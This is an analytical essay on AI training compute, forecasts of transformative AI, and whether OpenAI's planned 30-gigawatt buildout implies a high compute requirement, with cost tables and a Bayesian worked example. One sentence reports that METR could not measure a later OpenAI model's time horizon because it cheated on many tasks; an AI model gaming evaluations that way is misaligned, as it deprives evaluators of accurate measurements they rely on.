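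The argument also allows for early success that depends little on the size of training runs. Todd counted reasoning models as a new source of progress that hardly existed before 2024, and he expected at least one more discovery as important within four years. More compute makes such discoveries more likely because researchers can try more ideas. Slower growth in compute would therefore also slow algorithmic progress, which many forecasts treat as a separate trend.

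### Largest models of 2025 and 2026

Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5e26 FLOP, the largest amount known for a model released that year. For 2026, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, estimates about 1.3e27 FLOP for the initial training of the largest models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and an OpenAI model with the code name Spud. He supposes that each company spared about 300 megawatts of the one or two gigawatts it had in late 2025. That is about 200,000 H100s, which do 4e20 FLOP/s at peak in FP8:

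4e20 FLOP/s × 40% × 3 months ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

An estimate based on the size of OpenAI's fleet gives a similar figure. In 100 days, OpenAI could do 1.2e27 FLOP with 10 percent of the chips it had at the end of 2025, or 3.6e27 with 30 percent. If the fleet doubled in the first half of 2026, the same shares would give 2.4e27 to 7e27 for a run in the summer. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed the training compute of GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2, their flagship models of autumn 2026, but based on these calculations GPT-6 probably took between 1e27 and 7e27 FLOP.

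Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest real training runs is less than Dean expected. In Dean's forecast, Agent-1 took 4e27 FLOP in FP16, or 8e27 in FP8, and was due to finish training in February 2026, about when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Dean's figure includes post-training, which he put at about half of training compute in 2025, while Nesov's covers only the initial training. Counting initial training alone, Agent-1 was about three times larger than the largest real models. Aschenbrenner's lower projection of 100 times GPT-4's compute looks about right by comparison, since the largest runs had reached 62 times with more than a year left. His upper projection would require a further 15-fold increase by the end of 2027.

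Models seem to have come closer to the scenario's capabilities than to its training runs. The AI Futures Project judges that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace of its scenario. At 75 percent, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. However, the group is grading its own predictions and chose which ones to count, and its figure for coding uplift was well below the rest. Capabilities may have stayed closer to the scenario because developers needed less initial training than Dean assumed, or because they made up the difference with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Public figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

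The time horizon METR measured at an 80 percent success rate rose sixfold in a year, from 30 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 90 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and 186 minutes for Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR could not give a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, because the model cheated on so many of the tasks. The best models of late 2026 often finish day-long software tasks.

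Scores on broader tests rose too. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, up from a best score of about 5 percent in July 2025, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

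### What strong results at about 1e27 FLOP imply

These results put an upper limit on the compute needed for some kinds of work. With 2026 algorithms, an initial run of about 1e27 FLOP, followed by much further training, is enough for software tasks that take people several hours. If algorithms improve threefold a year, 1.3e27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 9e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Models trained on that amount, about a tenth of the 1e31 median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, now carry out long tasks. This is a further reason to give her lower anchors more weight than she did in 2020.

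Short-timeline forecasts don't show that transformative AI requires close to 1e27 FLOP. No model trained with that much compute has made the economy grow ten times faster, and companies have not replaced their remote workers with one. This is partly because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. But AI companies would be the first to notice if the models could already do nearly all of a software engineer's work, and even Anthropic staff's estimate of the uplift is far below the factor of 20 that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder.

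Nesov's FLOP count also omits the compute used for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and long reasoning at the time of use, which contribute much of what makes these models good. In AI 2027, 90 percent or more of training compute goes to post-training in 2027. If developers follow that path, the initial run could stay near 1e27 FLOP while the total compute needed to produce a capable model rises many times over. The AI Futures Project has itself come to doubt that a single figure for training compute determines capability.

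It is also unclear how much further models have to go to automate AI research. A 1e29 FLOP training run in 2030 would use about 77 times the raw compute of a 1.3e27 run in 2026. If algorithms kept becoming three times more efficient each year, it would have about 6,000 times the effective compute. Aschenbrenner's jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was larger, because raw compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times and better algorithms multiplied that by another 10 to 100 times. By his way of counting, OpenAI's 2030 model would be less than one such jump ahead of the models of early 2026. That might well be enough to automate AI research, because the early 2026 models are much closer to doing so than GPT-4 was.

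### Why many experts give later dates

Most experts outside the AI companies expect broad automation much later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, both assuming this happens this century.

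The panel's forecast differs from the short-timeline forecasts partly because they answer different questions. An Automated Coder has to replace one group of employees at one kind of company, while the panel's milestone isn't reached until AI beats strong professionals in every such occupation. The panel also answered before GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Forecasters have underestimated AI before. Situational Awareness recounts that in August 2021 professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do a year later on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent, far above the top of their range.

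Still, twenty years is a large gap, and there is a substantive argument for the later dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects.

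The argument is directly relevant to extrapolating from compute. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics or coding, and METR's tasks have results that can be scored. Much professional work can't be scored this way. Todd considers this the strongest argument against his own view. If AI makes an engineer's coding ten times faster, but coding is only half the job, the engineer gets less than twice as much done. The rest of the job is deciding what to build and working with other people, and it can take months to learn whether a decision was good.

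Recent coding results fit this picture, though not decisively. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from Cognition, grades AI-written code changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is far below GPT-6 Astra's score in mathematics, but FrontierCode 2.0 was only weeks old, and the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5 percent when it was new.

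Research taste, the ability to choose which experiments to run and to learn from the results, is the most important skill for automating research, and it is open-ended too. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans on a test of research taste. The test used tasks with checkable answers, so it may miss judgments that take years to prove right. If AI falls short on those, larger training runs could keep improving its coding and mathematics without producing the Automated Coder's successor, a system that can direct research as well as carry it out.

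## Does the buildout make sense only if transformative AI needs far more compute?

The training runs in most short-timeline forecasts would fit on the fleet OpenAI hopes to have by 2027 or 2028. But the company's plan runs to 2030, and SB Energy won't finish the Ohio campus OpenAI has leased until 2032. Some people take the later construction as a sign that OpenAI doesn't believe the forecasts.

People were already arguing about whether the buildout made sense in January 2025, just after OpenAI announced Stargate. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had topped a popular chatbot ranking with little compute. Jim Fan, a researcher at NVIDIA, wrote on X that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's would yield ten times more powerful AI from the chips companies already had and were building. One forum writer concluded that if such gains continued, OpenAI's plan to keep acquiring training compute into 2029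 was either a lie or a mistake. The writer withdrew part of the claim after someone replied that a company would want as much inference as possible at decisive moments, however little compute training took. Roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, similarly argued that the less compute a good model takes to train, the more it matters who owns the chips.

The forum writer kept one good objection, which is that if AI advances that fast, the outcome will probably be decided before anyone turns on the 2029 chips.

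### The argument in steps

The strongest version of the argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI really intends to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, and most of that capacity will arrive in 2028 or later.
2. If transformative AI needed only as much compute as short-timeline forecasts assume, OpenAI could train it by about 2028 on a much smaller fleet.
3. Capacity that arrived after that would be worth less to OpenAI than it costs.
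4. No other motive is strong enough to explain a plan of this size.
5. So OpenAI probably believes that transformative AI needs far more compute.
6. OpenAI knows more about the requirement than outsiders do.
7. So transformative AI probably does need far more compute.

The conclusion in this version is only that a high compute requirement is probable, so a single alternative explanation for the plan doesn't refute it. This version also separates OpenAI's beliefs about the requirement from the actual requirement.

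OpenAI's intention to build 30 gigawatts is hard to doubt, even though only about 8 are running or under construction. The argument is weaker on how many chips OpenAI would need if transformative AI took little compute, what chips would be worth once it exists, and what else might explain the plan.

### A low requirement still calls for a large fleet

The larger runs in the short-timeline forecasts use 2e28 to 8e28 FLOP. On Rubin chips, a 100-day run of that size takes between 1.2 and 4.8 gigawatts. A company that used 30 percent of its fleet for the run would need 4 to 16 gigawatts in total. At 10 percent, it would need 12 to 48 gigawatts.

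So a company that accepted these forecasts might want between a seventh of OpenAI's planned fleet and one and a half times that fleet. The argument is strongest at the bottom of that range, but recent practice is nearer the top. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said the leading labs use 50 percent of their compute for research, 10 percent for developing the actual models and 40 percent for inference. By his account, Anthropic's initial training of Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had multiple gigawatts.

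Research takes so much because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. As an invented example, suppose that transformative AI needs a final run of only 1e27 FLOP, but that researchers must first try 500 ideas at a tenth of that scale:

500 × 1e26 = 5e28 FLOP

In this example, the trials take 50 times as much compute as the final run, or as much as 3 gigawatts of Rubin chips provide in 100 days. The number of trials matters more than the size of the final run, so a low compute requirement for that run saves the company little compute overall. People who expect a new and much more efficient algorithm should find this especially plausible, since they think finding it is the hard part.

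Experiments can't justify unlimited compute, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that progress grows roughly with the logarithm of research compute, so each extra dollar adds less progress. He expects companies to end up using something like half their compute for research and the rest to earn the money that funds it.

The distinction between training models and using them may also be fading. Muppidi, a reporter at The Information, quotes Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, as saying that models would ideally be "constantly running" and always improving. If that happens, there will be no final training run after which the chips sit idle. But Hoeschele was describing an ideal, and OpenAI still releases models one after another.

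All of this explains why a company would want a large fleet before it builds transformative AI. Capacity that arrives afterward makes sense only if the chips still have a use.

### What chips are worth after transformative AI

An AI that can do a remote worker's job earns money only while it runs, and every copy needs chips. With Cotra's central estimate of the brain's speed, 1e15 FLOP/s, the number of copies that the 2030 fleet could run works out as follows:

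- 30 GW of Rubin ≈ 1.5e23 FLOP/s at peak, in FP8
- 1.5e23 ÷ 1e15 ≈ 150 million brains' worth of computation
- 150 million × 15% utilisation ≈ 22 million copies running at once
- 22 million × 3 ≈ 66 million full-time workers, because a copy can work 24 hours a day and a person works eight

Inference uses chips less efficiently than training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes 5 to 30 percent utilisation for inference.

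That article also includes an estimate of equivalent human workers that doesn't use the brain. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100-equivalents. A person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, so GPT-5's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a human one. In METR's tests, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and at that rate its output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The brain method gives only about 100,000 workers for the same chips.

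In *Compute as People*, the blogger caseymilkweed estimated that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, for tasks that models can already do. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (no relation to Dylan Patel) used a round figure of a million white-collar workers per gigawatt. The table applies each method to all 30 gigawatts. The cost column uses OpenAI's 2025 figure of $14 billion per gigawatt per year, or $420 billion a year for the fleet.

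| Method | Full-time workers on 30 GW | Cost per worker per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's guess for a transformative model, 1e16 FLOP/s | 6.6 million | $64,000 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 1 million per gigawatt | 30 million | $14,000 |
| Brain speed, 1e15 FLOP/s | 66 million | $6,400 |
| caseymilkweed, half an H100-hour per hour of work | 440 million | $950 |
| Epoch AI, counting GPT-5's tokens | 1.1 billion | $390 |

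Dwarkesh Patel valued a white-collar worker at $100,000 a year. Every figure in the last column is below that, so more capacity would pay for itself even on the least favourable count. His figures imply that a gigawatt would earn $100 billion a year. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was earning a little over $10 billion a year per gigawatt. A company that expected to have transformative AI in 2028 would therefore have reason to order more chips for 2030.

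The counts in the table span a factor of more than 150, and the high ones are probably too high for transformative AI. They are based on tasks that existing models can do, and those models are much smaller than a transformative one might be. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters for each token, whereas the brain-sized model in Cotra's anchors has 300 trillion. With a model a thousand times larger than GPT-5, the count in the last row falls to about a million workers at nearly $400,000 each, and few customers would pay that.

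But a model that large would also take an enormous amount of compute to train. If transformative AI needs little training compute, the model is probably small and takes little compute to run, so each gigawatt supports more workers. Chips would then be worth more after training than if training took a lot of compute, which is the opposite of what the argument requires.

Prices are a more serious problem. Tens of millions of new workers would push down the price of the work they do, as Dylan Patel pointed out about software engineers. He also thinks most of the value AI creates goes to its users, not the companies that sell it. Competitors would soon offer something similar, since the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Still, workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so prices could fall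 a long way before a $420 billion fleet lost money.

Businesses would also need time to adopt AI workers. Amodei thinks trillions of dollars in revenue could follow one or two years after AI reaches the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", or possibly as many as five. On that schedule, capacity arriving in 2030 would suit an AI trained in 2028 quite well.

The remaining objection is the forum writer's, that events would be decided by then. It has some force if AI speeds up its own development as much as the AI 2027 scenario assumes, because nobody can say what a contract signed in 2026 would be worth in that case. But the objection also applies to every other long-term investment. People who expect that scenario still have to decide what to do with their money, and claims on power and chips look like one of the better things to hold.

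### Buying for several dates

OpenAI can plan for more than one date. Someone who answered the forum writer's objection thought 2027 was the most likely date but found 2026 and 2032 plausible too, and would have hedged in OpenAI's position. At the usual pace of construction, OpenAI has to order capacity for 2030 by 2027, possibly before it knows which forecast is right. As someone later replied in that exchange, planning for 2029 makes sense under almost any expectations if it is cheap, and under far fewer if it is expensive.

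OpenAI will pay little for PORTS-Pike, the largest single project in the buildout, until its first phase is due in 2028. OpenAI said in its August 2026 announcement that it will begin paying "only as completed capacity becomes available for lease".

The terms are much less flexible afterwards, because the lease lasts 20 years. OpenAI is protected if the campus is late or the later phases never get permits, but it has far less protection if the campus is finished on time and OpenAI no longer wants the space. OpenAI has not said whether it can cancel a phase before completion.

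By a rough calculation, hedging alone may not justify the buildout. OpenAI projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, when it would average about 23 gigawatts if it grew steadily towards 30. That is about $15 billion of revenue per gigawatt, against a cost of about $14 billion. If OpenAI thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will have transformative AI by 2028, and chips added after that would be worthless in that case, their expected revenue is 60 percent of $15 billion, or $9 billion per gigawatt, and OpenAI should not order them. To break even, the chips would have to earn at least $12.5 billion per gigawatt if transformative AI did arrive by 2028.

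So hedging explains the plan only if chips keep most of their value after transformative AI arrives, which they probably would. Even without transformative AI, SpaceX has rented out spare capacity for $25 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt per year, two or three times the usual price, according to Dylan Patel.

Building too much and building too little also carry different risks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk if superintelligence came in three years instead of five. Meta can afford such a mistake more easily than a company that depends on outside money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much more cautious. He said that if he ordered $1 trillion a year of compute for the end of 2027 and revenue came to $800 billion,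 nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy.

OpenAI has already revised how much it thinks it can afford. In February 2026 it projected $600 billion, down from earlier talk of $1.4 trillion, according to Futurism, citing CNBC, though the larger figure may have covered a longer period. By July the projection had risen again. Nervous investors and growing sales could easily explain both changes, while it is hard to think of anything researchers learned about training requirements in those months that would.

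### OpenAI's own reasons

OpenAI says it is contracting for PORTS-Pike because of its "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". In April 2026 it described a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, better models attract more use, and the revenue pays for more compute. Neither statement depends on a view of how much compute transformative AI needs.

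Companies don't always give their real reasons, but the reasons they give can be checked against the numbers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries* reports figures from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, showing that revenue grew in step with capacity, at about $10 billion per gigawatt. Revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion at the end of 2025.

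OpenAI's revenue has to grow about 77 percent a year to get from $20 billion to $350 billion in 2030, and its capacity has to grow 74 percent a year to meet the plan. The planned capacity for 2030 is therefore almost exactly what OpenAI would get by projecting its revenue and assuming that it keeps needing a gigawatt for about every $10 billion.

A second method estimates the total fleet from the revenue earned by the chips that serve customers. In the first quarter of 2026, each dollar OpenAI spent on serving customers brought in about $1.63, or roughly $23 billion a year per gigawatt used for inference. Dylan Patel says Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion per gigawatt. The table shows how large the total fleet would be at two levels of revenue if 40 percent of the chips served customers.

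| OpenAI's revenue in 2030 | Fleet, at $23 billion per gigawatt of inference | Fleet, at $50 billion per gigawatt of inference |
|---|---|---|
| $350 billion, as OpenAI projects | 38 GW | 18 GW |
| $175 billion, half of that | 19 GW | 9 GW |

If OpenAI's revenue projection is right, ordinary business could therefore justify at least 18 gigawatts of the plan, and possibly all of it. At half the projected revenue, ordinary business would justify between a third and two thirds of the plan.

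These calculations rely on OpenAI's own projection, and the company has an incentive to be optimistic. They also count research as a normal cost of staying in business, which is fair only while competitors keep improving their models. Inference alone would take 7 to 15 gigawatts at the higher revenue. A gigawatt will also provide far more computing power in 2030 than in 2025, so customers would have to buy far more tokens to keep revenue per gigawatt steady.

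Demand has kept up so far. 鲍 and 张, citing the *New York Times*, report that OpenAI still considered itself very short of compute in September 2026. Friar claims that more capacity would have brought in customers faster. But Stan reports that OpenAI also projected, in the presentation it prepared in July, that it would burn $278 billion in cash. Investors will therefore have to pay for part of the buildout before customers do.

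Chip scarcity and fundraising would both give OpenAI reason to set a large target, whatever it believed about the compute needed for transformative AI. A company that reserves capacity early pays the usual $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, while one that needs it at short notice may pay several times more or find that a rival has taken it. OpenAI was also raising money. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion, including $30 billion from NVIDIA and $50 billion from Amazon, which both sell it computing power (OpenAI, *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The April memo compared OpenAI's 30 gigawatts in 2030 with the 7 to 8 gigawatts that OpenAI expected Anthropic to have at the end of 2027, Futurism reports. The three-year difference in dates makes the gap look larger than it is. Both motives probably inflated the target somewhat, though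 scarcity also gives OpenAI a reason to try to reach it.

### How far the plan should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to put these considerations together. It needs a starting probability for each possibility and the chance that OpenAI would have made a 30-gigawatt plan under each one:

new probability = (starting probability × chance of the plan) ÷ (sum of the same product over all the possibilities)

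Three possibilities are enough for an example:

- **Low:** a run of about 2e28 FLOP is enough, so OpenAI could train transformative AI by about 2028.
- **Middle:** it takes a run of about 1e29 FLOP with 2030 algorithms.
- **High:** it takes far more than any company could do in 2030, as Cotra's median implies.

OpenAI might believe that the compute requirement is low, middle or high, and each possibility starts with a probability of one third. Someone who finds the argument convincing might give OpenAI a 10 percent chance of making such a plan if it believed the requirement was low, 60 percent if middle and 50 percent if high. The probability that OpenAI believes the requirement is low then falls from 33 percent to 10 ÷ (10 + 60 + 50), or 8 percent.

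But this is a probability about OpenAI's belief, and OpenAI can be wrong. Suppose it holds the correct view 60% of the time and each of the wrong ones 20% of the time. If the requirement really is low, the chance of seeing the plan is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 28%. The same calculation gives 48% for the middle requirement and 44% for the high one. These chances are much closer together, so the plan is much weaker evidence. The probability that the requirement is low falls only from 33% to 23%.

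The table repeats the calculation for two other views of the plan. Each cell lists the low, middle and high requirement in that order.

| View of the plan | Chance of the plan | What OpenAI believes | The true requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later chips are nearly worthless if the requirement is low | 10%, 60%, 50% | 8%, 50%, 42% | 23%, 40%, 37% |
| Revenue and hedging justify most of it in any case | 50%, 60%, 40% | 33%, 40%, 27% | 33%, 36%, 31% |
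| Chips are worth more once transformative AI exists | 60%, 50%, 30% | 43%, 36%, 21% | 37%, 34%, 29% |

The view that revenue and hedging justify most of the plan fits the evidence best, because meeting OpenAI's sales projections would alone require a fleet of about this size. On that view, the plan barely changes the probabilities of different compute requirements for transformative AI. Someone who starts with 60 percent on a low requirement and 20 percent on each of the two higher ones stays at 60 percent on the low one. Even on the view most favourable to the argument that the buildout makes sense only with a much higher requirement, that figure falls only to 48 percent.

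The 60 percent accuracy is invented too. OpenAI knows things that outsiders don't, such as how its unreleased models improve with scale. But nobody has trained a transformative model, and people inside AI companies disagree about how much compute one would need. If OpenAI were right 90 percent of the time, the probability of a low requirement in the first row would fall to 12 percent, so the argument is stronger for anyone who trusts the company's judgement that much.

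The size of the largest site is better evidence than the plan's total. A 1e29 run takes about 6 gigawatts of Rubin chips for 100 days, while a 2e28 run would fit at a site the size of the one in Shackelford County. PORTS-Pike is the first of OpenAI's named sites that could hold the larger run, from about the end of 2031. That suggests OpenAI wants at least the option of much larger runs than the short-timeline forecasts need, although a big site with its own power supply is also useful for inference.

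The timing of the buildout could also help answer this question, because a company that expected transformative AI by 2028 should want its chips as early as possible. The memo's milestones fit this. If "low-double-digit" means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year until then and only about 1.4-fold a year afterwards. But OpenAI's spending projection and construction schedule both suggest that most of the growth will come later.

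### Thirty gigawatts is small for a high requirement

OpenAI's choice of 30 gigawatts would be strange if it believed transformative AI needed about as much compute as Cotra estimates. Her median is about 1.5e35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which falls to 2.5e30 FLOP in 2030 if algorithms improve threefold a year. A 100-day run of that size would take 150 gigawatts of Rubin chips, and a company that gave it 30 percent of its fleet would need about 500 gigawatts in total.

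No company could get that many. Dylan Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. If 2030 is like 2029, the world would have around 400 gigawatts by the end of that year. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would then be 7 or 8 percent of the total, down from the 10 to 15 percent of the world's computing power it had at the end of 2025.

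Someone who believes the high requirement could still defend the plan on the grounds that algorithms will keep improving. A 1e29 run would be 25 times too small in 2030, but if algorithms improved threefold a year, a run of that size would be enough about three years later. If progress slowed after 2030, so that the compute needed halved only every two years, it would take about nine years. The plan could therefore suit someone who accepts Cotra's median and also expects fast progress, and that person would expect transformative AI around 2033, which is not a long timeline.

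The size of the fleet fits best with an intermediate compute requirement, one that a company could just about reach around 2030. It also fits with OpenAI having no view on how much compute transformative AI needs, because a company that simply follows the scaling trend would arrive at a similar number. Yusuf Mahmood, quoted in *Stargate AI-1*, said in January 2025 that Stargate should have surprised nobody, since $500 billion by 2029 was consistent with what Epoch AI had already published about how far training could scale by 2030.

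People have drawn the same conclusion from companies that bought too little compute. When Microsoft pulled back from some data center plans in spring 2025, another forum writer asked what the company knew that contradicted AGI by 2027. In the February interview, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel he had a hunch, at about even odds, that AI would match a country of geniuses within one to three years. Patel answered that someone who believed this should want as big a data center as possible, and that Anthropic's restraint made more sense for a company that thought the goal was ten years away.

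Amodei rejected that reading. He was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow, and buying compute a year too early would mean bankruptcy. He also said the whole industry was on course to spend several trillion dollars a year on compute by 2028 or 2029.

If large compute purchases are evidence that transformative AI is distant, then small purchases should be evidence that it is near. People who read both as evidence for long timelines are not learning anything from the spending. A cautious company and a bold one can hold the same view about AI and buy very different amounts because they have different investors and customers.

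### Why compute cannot keep growing at this pace

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this pace can't continue beyond the next few years unless the economy starts growing much faster. If so, OpenAI may not be able to rely on a few more years of such growth after 2030 to meet a high compute requirement for transformative AI.

The limit comes when OpenAI and Anthropic are already buying most of the world's chips, which Dylan Patel thinks could happen soon. He expects the two companies to take 40 to 50 percent of new capacity in 2027, and says they would need 70 to 80 percent in 2028 to reach a combined 100 gigawatts.

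To keep chip production growing fourfold a year after that, with chips becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the world would have to roughly triple its spending on AI hardware every year. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of world output. Even if it only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Developers must also spend some of this money on power plants and buildings before the chips arrive.

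OpenAI's plan already allows for slower growth in compute spending. That spending has been growing about threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings. If it kept tripling from the $50 billion planned for 2026, it would total $650 billion by the end of 2028, and the $750 billion meant to last through 2030 would run out early in 2029.

A slowdown would also make it harder to plan for a high compute requirement. Cotra's median estimate implies 500 gigawatts in 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion a year at OpenAI's 2025 prices, and no company could expect to rent that much soon after that. OpenAI would have to wait for better algorithms and meanwhile pay for its 30 gigawatts out of ordinary revenue.

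The limit also creates a difficulty for the opposite view. If transformative AI arrived in 2028 and the economy began growing by 30 percent a year, money for far more than 30 gigawatts would soon be available, and a 2030 plan based on that expectation would be much larger. Amodei's fear of bankruptcy explains why nobody makes such a plan. Lenders in 2026 will finance data centers against the revenue they can foresee, whatever the borrower expects to happen in 2028.
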